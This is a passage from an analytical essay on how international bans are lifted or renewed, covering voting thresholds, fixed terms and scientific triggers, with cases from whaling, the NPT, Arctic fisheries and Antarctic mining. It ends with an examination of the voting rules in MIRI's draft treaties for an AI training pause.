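where p is 0.3 or 0.8 and C(15, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of 15.

| Votes needed to lift | Chance of lifting if the activity is unsafe | Chance of lifting if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 5% | 99.6% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 0.4% | 94% |
| 12 (three quarters) | 0.01% | 65% |
| 15 (unanimity) | About 1 in 70 million | 3.5% |

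Raising the threshold from 8 votes to 10 prevents more than 90% of wrongful liftings and only slightly increases the chance that a safe activity stays banned. Raising it from 12 to 15 is usually not worthwhile, because it removes a risk of wrongful lifting of about one in 11,000 and keeps a safe activity banned 96% of the time.

Requiring 12 votes instead of 11 changes the outcome only when exactly 11 members vote to lift the ban. That happens 18.8 per cent of the time if the activity is safe and 0.058 per cent of the time if it is unsafe, a ratio of about 323. If members start out thinking safe and unsafe are equally likely, they should require the twelfth vote only if lifting the ban on an unsafe activity does at least 323 times as much harm as keeping it on a safe one.

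| Harm of wrongful lifting, relative to wrongful keeping | Best threshold out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 9 |
| 10 times | 10 |
| 100 times | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 12 |
| 10,000 times | 13 |

Unanimity is best only when the ratio is above about 260,000. If members initially think the activity is nine times as likely to be unsafe as safe, they should require about one more vote than the table shows.

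A higher threshold is better when members vote repeatedly. If they voted at ten meetings, with fresh evidence each time, they would have a 40 per cent chance of lifting the ban on an unsafe activity at least once under a simple-majority rule. Under a 12-vote rule, that chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent, and a ban on a safe activity would still have a 96 per cent chance of ending within three meetings.

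### Shared evidence and fixed interests

These figures are too optimistic, because members of a treaty body often rely on the same scientific report. If that report has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding an unsafe activity safe, and members then vote as if the activity were safe, the chance of wrongly lifting the ban under the 12-vote rule rises from 0.01 per cent to just over 3 per cent. Requiring a thirteenth vote would reduce that chance only to 2 per cent, whereas requiring a second, independent report to also find the activity safe would reduce it to less than 0.2 per cent.

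Near-unanimity can even be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts that someone may have captured, for instance by bribing or threatening the judges. A captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when every judge votes the same way, so a little dissent makes a conviction more credible. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, followed this logic and acquitted any defendant whom all the judges wanted to convict.

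Some members also vote for their own interests regardless of the evidence. If three of the 15 always vote to keep the ban, the 12-vote rule requires all the others to vote to lift it. The chance of lifting a ban on a safe activity then falls from 65 to 7 per cent. If three always vote to lift, the chance of lifting a ban on a dangerous activity rises about eighteenfold, to 0.17 per cent.

### How unanimity can backfire

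Members who care only about the right answer may still vote against their own judgment. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in 1998 for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that in that case the others all saw evidence of guilt, and vote to convict too. If many jurors reason this way, the jury can convict innocent people more often than it would under a lower threshold.

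The same can happen in the 15-member body. Suppose lifting the ban takes all 15 votes, wrongly lifting it is ten times as harmful as wrongly keeping it, and members start with even odds that lifting is safe. If the other 14 members all honestly vote to lift, the odds that lifting is safe are about 260,000 to one even after the last member counts its own doubts, so it should vote to lift too. But if every doubtful member did this, the votes would give no information about whether lifting is safe.

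In equilibrium, a doubtful member votes to lift the ban about 59 per cent of the time. The body then lifts it 0.6 per cent of the time if the activity is unsafe and 28 per cent of the time if it is safe. Under a ten-vote rule, those figures improve to 0.4 and 94 per cent, and members have no reason to vote against their judgment.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested this theory in the laboratory with groups of three or six people, who voted by majority or unanimity, with or without talking first. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, as the theory predicted, but the groups' decisions did not fully match its predictions. Diplomats usually discuss a proposal at length before they vote, so they can share their doubts instead of guessing at one another's.

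### The costs of being outvoted and of deciding

Many disputes over a ban are about who gains and who loses rather than about what is safe. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two drawbacks of a voting rule. One is the harm a member expects from decisions it opposes, which falls as the threshold rises and disappears under unanimity. The other is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, which rises steeply near unanimity because each holdout can demand concessions. The best threshold, which need not be one half, minimizes the two combined.

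Guttman replied in 1998 that unanimity also blocks many changes that would do more good than harm. According to *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn 2008), he found that simple majority is best if the aim is to minimise both harmful changes passed and beneficial changes blocked, and the situation is symmetric. Buchanan and Tullock's argument also gives more weight to members harmed by a change than to those harmed by the existing rule. When a ban continues by default, a minority's votes can keep it in place for decades, harming states that want to resume the activity.

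Supporters and opponents of a change often have unequal stakes, and *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) gives a formula for how this affects the threshold. If each supporter gains G and each opponent loses L, the change does more good than harm when supporters make up more than L/(G + L) of the members. With equal stakes, this is one half. A three-quarters rule fits a ban if lifting it would harm each opponent three times as much as it would benefit each supporter.

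No fixed threshold can suit every vote, since the stakes change. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, consider all the main systems unsatisfactory because it is hard to allow efficient decisions while also protecting members' legitimate interests. They discuss quadratic voting, in which members pay for votes and n votes cost n² units. A member with three times as much at stake would buy about three times as many votes. They accept that governments may find this too unusual to adopt soon. Quadratic voting would also favour rich states unless every member had the same budget.

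### Decisions that members cannot undo

Members could reinstate a whaling ban after a bad season, but they could not restore nodules mined from the seabed. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) modelled repeated votes between a reversible option and a final one. The share of voters who would gain from the final option in the short term varies from one vote to the next. If it averages 40 per cent, and voters value the next period at least 83 per cent as much as the present one, the group does best never to take the final option, even when a majority would temporarily gain from it.

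Under simple majority, a group may choose change even when it would do better to wait. Voters who expect the others to choose change soon see little point in waiting, so they vote for their short-term gain and bring about the change they expected. A high enough threshold prevents this. Moldovanu and Rosar found that a threshold that is too low can do much more harm than one that is too high. They acknowledge that a high threshold lets a minority impose the status quo, which is especially harmful if change is likely to become the better choice.

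Messner and Polborn's model supports a more moderate threshold. Its voters can approve an irreversible project now, or wait one period and learn whether they would gain from it later. Averaged over many projects, the best threshold for a large group lies between about 64 per cent and two thirds. But the model assumes that each voter is as likely to gain as to lose in any period, and that there is only one later vote. An argument for a three-quarters threshold has to assume that harms outweigh gains, or that the future is longer than in this model.

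A high threshold can also speed up a decision. In the same model, voters who fear that a good project will fail in the next vote may support it now, before they know whether they will gain from it.

### Commitment and compliance

A ban may be valuable partly because people expect it to last. Companies that expect it to end soon have reason to keep staff and equipment ready. Yet members may be tempted to lift it for a quick gain. Economists study the same problem in central banks, which promise low inflation and are later tempted to allow more.

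Dal Bó (2006), in *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility*, argues that a committee can reduce this problem by requiring a supermajority to change its policy. Ordinary temptations then sway too few members to change it, but a large shock can sway enough. An earlier version, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), also argues that members choosing a rule by simple majority would pick the supermajority that gives the median voter's preferred mix of commitment and flexibility. But if more than a quarter of members would vote to keep a ban whatever happened, a three-quarters rule provides commitment without flexibility.

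A committee's commitment is also worth little if governments ignore its decisions. Maggi and Morelli start from the premise that international organisations mostly cannot force a state to comply. An outvoted government complies only if it values future cooperation more than what it would gain by defecting now. Suppose it loses 3 units once by complying and expects to gain 0.2 units from cooperation in each later year. If it values each year's gain at 95 per cent of the previous year's, the future gains are worth 3.8 units in total and it complies. At 90 per cent, they are worth 1.8 units and it defects.

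Raising the threshold from two thirds to nine tenths would not solve this, because any outvoted state would have just as much reason to defect. Under unanimity no state is outvoted, so in Maggi and Morelli's model the best rule that governments will obey is either the ideal majority or unanimity, never a threshold in between. Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable, decisions are frequent and members' interests are similar. Some organisations may need unanimity only for high-stakes matters, as the EU requires for foreign policy.

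The compliance problem is greatest when members impose a ban, because an outvoted government has to give up an activity it wants to continue. A government that loses a vote on lifting a ban doesn't have to do anything. The basic model also assumes that joint action fails unless every member takes part, but some bans are less fragile. The whaling ban, for example, didn't fail when a few countries kept hunting.

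### Whether members will risk a trial

Members sometimes need to try an activity to learn who would benefit. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) identifies two fears that make groups too reluctant to experiment. One is the "loser trap", in which members who benefit from the trial form a majority and make the change permanent for everyone. The other is "winner frustration", in which a member benefits but the others end the trial.

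Suppose 15 members decide by simple majority whether to try a change that would give winners twice the benefit everyone gets from the existing rule, and losers nothing. By Strulovici's formula, even if a trial revealed the winners almost at once, members would refuse to start it unless each had at least a 43 per cent chance of winning. A single decision-maker would run the same trial however small the chance of winning.

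Requiring unanimity to continue the trial removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse. Strulovici found that no fixed threshold is best in every case. In his main model, the efficient rule raises the threshold for continuing on a schedule agreed at the outset, because a worthwhile change should produce more winners over time. *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study of a simpler version of the model, gives some reason for caution, since groups did better under simple majority than under the rule that theory recommended.

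### The case against supermajorities

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* that supermajority rules treat voters' judgments unequally, because a vote for the status quo counts for more than a vote for change. She adds that the minorities these rules protect are often powerful rather than vulnerable. She would instead restrain hasty majorities through measures such as delay and repeated deliberation.

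In the 15-member example, her alternative of requiring a simple majority at two separate meetings, with fresh evidence each time, works better than a single two-thirds vote whether the activity is safe or unsafe. Members lift the ban 99 per cent of the time if the activity is safe and 0.25 per cent of the time if it is unsafe. The advantage comes from collecting 30 judgments instead of 15, so it disappears if members repeat their earlier votes. A second vote could therefore add a lot if it follows a new scientific assessment, but would probably add little if the only change is that a month has passed.

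Schwartzberg's point about equality is weaker for treaty bodies than for national electorates. One vote per state already gives St Kitts and Nevis the same weight as India, so a simple majority of states may represent a small minority of people. Even for electorates, Qvortrup and Trueblood argue in *The Case for Supermajority Requirements in Referendums* that binding constitutional referendums need a supermajority to provide the equality that majority rule promises. Her warning about powerful minorities does apply to treaties, especially when members try to adopt a ban.

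### The autonomous weapons talks of 2026

A high bar for adoption makes an activity harder to ban. In the 15-member body, each member votes to ban an unsafe activity with probability 0.7. The body adopts the ban 95 per cent of the time under a simple majority rule, 30 per cent under a 12-vote rule and 0.5 per cent under unanimity.

Governments ran into this problem in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. They were discussing weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a person approving each strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by these weapons. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus,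 and the proposal failed (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*).

About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". They gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

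The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross considered it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before. Nakamitsu has a point, since the parties had not previously agreed to develop an instrument. But the same obstacle had stopped them at their 2021 review conference, which ended with a mandate for ten days of further talks. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel.

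A three-quarters rule would have required 96 votes if all 128 parties had voted, so 100 supporters would have been enough. But they could not have bound the opponents, because a new protocol to the convention applies only to states that accept it. Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021 that supporters negotiate a separate treaty, as governments had done for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons may therefore have to choose between a treaty that some of the main developers don't join and more talks that include them.

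### Easy to impose, hard to lift

A treaty could require fewer votes to impose a ban than to lift one. If the 15-member body imposed bans by 8 votes and lifted them by 12, it would ban an unsafe activity 95 per cent of the time and a safe one only 0.4 per cent of the time. It would also rarely lift a ban that was still needed.

The number of votes needed to impose a ban and the number needed to lift it must add up to more than the number of members. If a body of 15 could impose a ban with 6 votes and lift it with 8, a group of 7 members could keep imposing the ban and the other 8 could keep lifting it, indefinitely. Maggi and Morelli give this kind of instability as a reason to avoid thresholds of half or less.

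Neither the whaling commission nor CITES has such a rule. States have good reason to resist asymmetric thresholds, because a brief, narrow majority could bind the rest for decades. In a body of 60 members, 31 could impose a ban over the objections of 29. The opponents could block the ban by winning over one supporter before the vote, but once it passed they would need to win over 16 to reach the 45 votes required to lift it.

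Governments that carry out the activity have the most to lose from such a rule, and their participation matters most to a ban. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, concludes that states readily accept unanimity but struggle to act under it, while majority voting makes action easier but deters powerful states. States may also want an exit clause as the kind of insurance Helfer describes. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. An asymmetric rule could therefore produce a ban that is hard to lift but that members can easily leave.

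Governments are more willing to accept a low bar for restoring a restriction they have already agreed to, as they did with the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran and the CITES Standing Committee's power to halt the elephant trade. A treaty could likewise require three quarters of the votes to adopt a ban or start a trial lifting, but only a third to end the trial and restore the ban. Members who feared the loser trap would then have less reason to oppose a trial, but those who hoped to gain from it would worry more that others would end it early.

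## How long the ban should run and what should end it

The drafters of an AI pause have to decide how long it runs and whether anything besides a vote can end it, as well as how many votes it takes to lift it. Past treaties have set bans to end on a fixed date, after a scientific finding or once new rules for the activity are in place, and some have combined these conditions.

### Why governments agree to fixed terms

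End dates are normal in international law, though they can look like a sign of weak commitment. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements and found that the typical one has a fixed term. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements had fixed terms.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that governments choose fixed terms because of uncertainty. A government that signs an agreement can't know who will gain from it in ten years, after prices, technology or politics have changed. It may refuse to sign an open-ended deal, or sign and later break it. If the term is short, it can bear to keep its word until the end and then renegotiate. Her main example is the international coffee agreements. The first, in 1962, gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil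 and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A fixed term let both sides sign. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The cooperation lasted about 25 years through a series of short agreements.

Fixed terms may also make talks shorter. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that governments took twice as long to negotiate agreements without a fixed term. This could be partly because governments leave out the end date when the subject is important, and important subjects take longer anyway. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that, besides uncertainty, the laws and institutions already in place when governments negotiate have a good deal of influence on whether they choose a fixed term.

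Coffee is an imperfect model for a ban on a dangerous activity. Exporters lose money when talks on new quotas fail, but they can try again the next year, whereas a dangerous activity may do damage during a lapse that no later agreement can reverse. A ban can lapse because members disagree about how long to renew it, as the WTO's ban on digital duties did. The case for a fixed term is strongest where a lapse of a year or two would do little harm.

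### How a 25-year term became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars all its members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes how America's European allies objected to this. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind in nuclear technology. Italy's delegate warned that an "iron corset" that could not adjust to history might burst.

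During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed a term that would renew automatically but let each government leave at the end of a period on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected this because it made leaving too easy, and the negotiators settled on 25 years, about as long as the nuclear era had lasted by then. A conference would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. The decision needed a majority of all the parties, so being absent had the same effect as voting no. There were about 178 parties in 1995, so a decision required 90 votes.

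By then the European allies no longer objected, and the opposition came from developing countries. These countries complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and they would lose the chance to withhold renewal if the extension was indefinite. Diplomats discussed several alternatives. A "green-light" extension would have ended the treaty after each period unless a majority voted to go on, while a "red-light" extension would have continued it unless a majority voted to stop. A conditional extension would have depended on progress in disarmament.

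According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), 111 governments sponsored a Canadian proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely, and 14 sponsored a rival proposal, which Malaysia, one of its backers, described as a rolling extension in 25-year periods. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, concluded that a majority supported indefinite extension, and on 11 May the conference adopted it without a vote. Malaysia protested that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently. For the Canadian proposal to fail in a secret ballot, at least 22 of its 111 sponsors would have had to abandon it, and more if any other government supported it. The United States had campaigned hard for the extension, so some of the support may have been reluctant, but that many defections seem unlikely.

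The supporters could have won a vote, but they made concessions to get wider agreement. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, explain that Indonesia and South Africa tied the treaty's extension to stronger reviews and a list of disarmament goals. The conference agreed to hold a review every five years, each with three preparatory sessions. It also called for a nuclear test ban treaty by September 1996 and for negotiations on the material used in bombs. The Acronym Institute reported that Arab states, led by Egypt, had made their agreement depend on progress over Israel's nuclear programme. The package therefore included a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

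The extension took effect at once, but most of what the governments that wanted disarmament received in return depended on later agreements. The test ban treaty was completed on time but has never entered into force. Governments have not concluded a treaty on bomb material or created the Middle Eastern zone. Southern African ivory sellers made a similar mistake in 2007, when they accepted an immediate moratorium on new proposals in exchange for the promise of a future mechanism. With a rolling 25-year term, the governments that wanted disarmament would have had another chance to bargain in 2020.

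The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Its president called the result "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), the German research institute SWP rejected the idea that another failure would be catastrophic for the treaty. SWP has the better argument, at least on whether the treaty lasts, because a failed review has no legal effect on the treaty, which still has 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). If the treaty had needed renewal in 2026, the same disputes could have put it at risk.

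### One objection in the Arctic

The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, signed in October 2018, bars vessels from nine countries and the European Union from fishing there commercially until there are rules for managing the stocks. The parties, which include Russia, China and the United States, acted before anyone had started fishing there, because the ice that used to make it impossible is retreating. According to Arctic Portal, the agreement took effect on 25 June 2021, after all ten parties had ratified it.

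The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement has a first term of 16 years, which runs until June 2037. It then renews for five years at a time unless a party formally objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months before the term ends. Automatic renewal is safer than the WTO's arrangement, under which members had to agree on a new text each time. But a single party's objection is enough to end the agreement for all ten.

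Suppose each of the ten parties has a 2 per cent chance of objecting at each renewal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects at a given renewal is 0.98 to the power of 10, or about 82 per cent. The chance that the agreement survives four renewals and lasts until 2057 is about 45 per cent. If ending it took two objections instead of one, that chance would rise to about 94 per cent. Governments that want an end date could therefore keep it and still remove most of the risk from one unhappy member. The change would help less if several parties were likely to object for the same reason, such as the discovery of a large stock of cod.

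A party can also leave on six months' notice, which frees only itself. A government that wanted the fish to itself would do better to leave than to object to the renewal, since its competitors would still be under the ban. But the agreement commits the remaining parties to deter fishing by outsiders that undermines it. Objecting to the renewal would end that commitment too, so a government that expected the others to act against its fishing might prefer to object.

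The parties meet at least every two years and consider whether the fish could support a sustainable fishery. If they think so, they can decide to start negotiating a new organisation to manage it. Such decisions are made by consensus, and any party can insist that a question is important enough to need it. One government can therefore block those negotiations before the term expires in 2037, and can also end the ban when it expires.

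The first of these vetoes may be avoidable, because the agreement also permits fishing under the rules of an existing regional fisheries organisation, and the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission has authority over part of the area. If new rules can end a ban, its drafters should specify which body may write them.

The ban has had an easy start because the parties gave up little by signing. They thought commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable in the near future. The renewal in 2037 may be harder if the ice has gone and the surveys have found fish.

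### The whaling formula that nobody switched on

The Arctic parties kept their scientific test separate from the decision to fish. Many supporters of whaling in the whaling commission expected that finishing the science would lead to new quotas.

The 1982 moratorium promised a scientific review, which gave them some reason to think so. The commission's scientists then spent more than eight years on a formula called the Revised Management Procedure, which uses past catches and population surveys to calculate how many whales hunters can safely take. The scientists tested it on simulated whale populations, including cases in which the data were wrong. It allows no catch from a stock that they estimate to be below 54 per cent of its original size.

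The commission accepted a draft in 1992, but at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto it declined to adopt the finished work. Philip Hammond, the British chairman of its scientific committee, resigned. He said the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political", according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*.

A year later members accepted the formula in the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994). But the same resolution barred its use until the commission had completed several further steps:

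- an inspection and observation scheme that dealt with false catch reports;
- more detailed guidelines for surveys, with enough international participation;
- arrangements to keep total catches within the limits;
- the addition of the formula and the rest of the scheme to the Schedule.

The last step alone needed three quarters of the votes, and the commission would then have had to approve each catch limit. The science had not eliminated any of the votes required before whalers could get a legal quota.

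Some of the extra steps were reasonable. The commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had hidden large catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. A formula that relies on past catches can go wrong if governments lie about them, and safe limits are of little use if nobody checks what the boats bring in. Hammond's complaint was also fair, because some members would have opposed whaling however good the formula was. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* stated that Britain opposed all whaling except limited hunts by indigenous communities. A government with that position gains nothing by helping to complete an inspection scheme that would bring commercial whaling closer. This may help explain why the talks on the scheme stalled.

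The commission has never used the formula it ordered to set a commercial catch limit. Japan now uses that formula to set its own quotas outside the commission.

Drafters who want a scientific finding to matter must specify its effect in the text. They can make the ban end automatically, but then the outcome depends on the people who certify the finding, and governments will put pressure on them. They can instead have the finding lower the number of votes needed to end the ban. In 2006 the whaling side won a symbolic vote by 33 to 32. If completing the formula had reduced the threshold from three quarters to a simple majority, a similar vote could have ended the moratorium. With a two-thirds threshold, it would have needed 44 of the 65 votes and failed by a wide margin. Drafters can also make the finding necessary but not sufficient, leaving members free to keep the ban for other reasons.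 That is legitimate, but they should state it plainly in the text so that no government joins expecting the finding alone to end the ban.

### How a mining agreement became a mining ban

In Antarctica, governments first tried to write rules for mining and then banned it. In 1977 the consultative parties, the states that vote at Antarctic Treaty meetings, called for restraint on mineral exploration while they worked on the rules. They began formal negotiations in 1982 and adopted a convention in Wellington in June 1988. The convention would have allowed mining under strict controls and required consensus to open an area to mining.

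Six years of negotiation produced a text that every consultative party could accept in 1988, but the convention could not take effect unless the countries that claim territory in Antarctica ratified it. Two of them, Australia and France, turned against it in 1989, soon after an Argentine ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* calls this a rapid change in thinking. The two governments' refusal to ratify was enough to stop the convention, and they campaigned for full environmental protection instead.

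The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, known as the Madrid Protocol, followed in October 1991. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The Protocol required ratification by all 26 consultative parties and took effect on 14 January 1998.

Many people believe that the mining ban expires in 2048. It does not. The Protocol has no end date, and ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, from a coalition of environmental groups, explains that even a review in 2048 would happen only if a government asked for one. What changes in that year is the procedure for amending the ban, which Article 25 sets out:

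1. **Before 14 January 2048**, every consultative party must agree to a change and ratify it. There have been 29 of them in recent years. This route stays open afterwards.
2. **From that date**, any consultative party can request a review conference. If none does, there is no conference.
3. **Adoption:** the conference can adopt a change by a majority of all parties to the Protocol, as long as this includes three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means 20 of them.
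4. **Ratification:** the change takes effect only when three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones.
5. **Replacement rules:** a proposal to change the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The ban continues until such a regime is in force.
6. **Exit:** if a change to the ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party can give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. It is free two years later.

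At the third step, the conference can outvote six of the original 26 states, but at the fourth, any of the 26 can veto lifting the ban by refusing to ratify the change. The three newer consultative parties have no such veto. The requirement that three quarters of consultative parties ratify adds nothing for now, because ratification by the original 26 would satisfy it until there were more than 34 consultative parties.

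Because of the exit right, a state that uses that veto risks driving other states out of the ban. An earlier draft, from April 1991, would have required every consultative party to agree to any change. The United States insisted on a looser rule, and the governments accepted the exit right as part of the compromise. If 25 of the original states ratified a mining regime and one refused, the regime would not take effect, but after three years the other 25 could all begin to leave, and the ban would then lose most of the countries it applied to.

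Supporters of the ban would therefore be safer if they stopped a proposal at the conference. Seven of the original 26 states can do that, and the exit right arises only if the conference adopts a change. Even if a conference adopted one on the first possible day, no state could leave by this route before January 2053. The Protocol contains no other right of withdrawal, and Koremenos notes that international law generally presumes against leaving a treaty that does not provide for it.

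The Protocol also makes it harder to use two routes that whaling countries have taken. It forbids reservations, so no government can use one to exempt itself from the ban, as Iceland later did in the whaling commission. It does exempt research, but a party that suspects another of mining and calling it research can seek a ruling. If a year of consultations fails, it can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice without the other side's consent, although no tribunal may rule on the territorial claims.

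The Antarctic mining ban is probably the best-designed ban among the cases here, though it has not been tested much. Ice, distance and cost have kept mining companies away from Antarctica, and nobody knows how the consultative parties would behave if a valuable deposit became cheap to reach.

### Choosing an ending

The endings differ mainly in who can use delay to get their way.

| What ends the ban | Who can bring the end about | Who can hold it up | Main danger |
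|---|---|---|---|
| A date, with renewal by consensus | Any one member | Nobody, once a member has objected | The ban lapses while the activity is still dangerous |
| A vote | Enough members to reach the threshold | A blocking minority | The ban outlasts its purpose, or ends because of a passing change in membership |
| A scientific finding | Those who certify it, if lifting follows automatically | Members who must act on it, if lifting does not | Pressure on the experts, or a finding with no effect |
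| A replacement regime | Members who can adopt it and bring it into force | Any member whose ratification the treaty requires | Members never finish the new rules |

When governments don't know how long an activity will stay dangerous, a review date is usually better than an expiry date. It gives doubtful members a regular chance to raise their concerns, which is what made them willing to accept fixed terms in the past, and the ban stays in place if a review fails. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has remained in force after three failed reviews in a row. But a review alone is unlikely to give doubtful members much leverage, so they may ask for something else in return, and they would be wise to get it before they give up the end date.

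A replacement regime is the best protection against an unregulated restart, which could follow if the Arctic agreement simply expired. But opponents can refuse to finish the rules, as happened with whale inspections. The Antarctic exit right discourages such obstruction, but it would be dangerous for an activity in which one departure pushes rivals to follow, such as nuclear testing.

A less risky method is to lower the voting threshold if an independent panel finds the activity safe. The treaty could require the panel to report by a set date. In the earlier example of a body with 60 members, 36 wanted to lift the ban and needed 45 votes. If a finding of safety reduced the threshold to 40, supporters would have to win over four opponents instead of nine. The ban should still end only when inspectors are at work. The same 40 votes should be enough to adopt the inspection rules, without separate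 ratification, because otherwise a few governments could accept the finding and still keep the ban indefinitely by stalling on the inspections.

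## What draft agreements say about lifting an AI pause

Training a frontier AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Most drafts of an AI pause cap the computation a single training run may use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Computation is easier to measure, and inspectors can track the thousands of expensive chips that a large run needs.

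A fixed cap on training computation becomes looser over time because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for five years would allow models that would take about 240 times as much computation to train today. It therefore matters who can lower the cap during an AI pause, as well as who can raise it.

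### A simple majority of fifteen governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects catastrophe if companies use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It has published two draft agreements. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The second is the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues.

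Both drafts ban the development of superintelligence and set the same caps:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it first and get permission.

Some companies had already used more training compute than the main cap allows. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly to leave a margin for better methods.

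In the book draft, a new agency enforces the caps under a council of 15 governments. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are elected for two-year terms, five each year. The agency's director-general proposes changes to the caps, and the council tries to reach consensus on them. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

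The pause therefore stays in force until members vote to lift it, but a simple majority of votes cast is enough. If all 15 members vote, eight can raise the cap. The quorum is ten, so six votes are enough at a poorly attended meeting, and fewer if some members abstain. The United States and China have one vote each and no veto. Five of the 15 seats are up for election every year, so a determined group of governments could gain a majority as quickly as pro-whaling governments did in 2006. Those governments still could not change any catch limit because that required more than a majority, whereas a majority here could raise the cap.

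The director-general provides some protection, because the draft gives the agency's staff the power to propose new caps. Replacing a director-general takes two thirds of the council, so eight members who wanted a higher cap but faced a reluctant director-general would need two more votes.

The council also needs a two-thirds vote to exempt a developer from the cap for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and the director-general must consider the activity safe. If every member votes, exempting one medical model takes ten votes, while raising the cap for every model takes eight. The lower threshold for raising the cap looks like an oversight, and requiring two thirds for any increase would correct it.

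Another clause lets a developer go ahead with a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if it reports the run and the agency does not reply within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, so the clause is much less risky than the Seabed Authority's rule on mining plans. But an overworked agency could still approve a run by accident if it misses the deadline.

The main text is far harder to change than the caps. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and all parties must accept it. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Changing the voting rules requires the same procedure, so a council majority cannot lower its own threshold, though it can already raise the caps. The draft requires the amendment procedure for "fundamental revisions" of an article's purpose, but does not specify how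 large an increase in the caps would count as fundamental.

### A council of two

In the November paper, Scher and colleagues replace the 15-member council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted". A technical body can adjust the caps and many definitions, but either government can veto its decisions. The pause therefore continues unless both governments accept a change.

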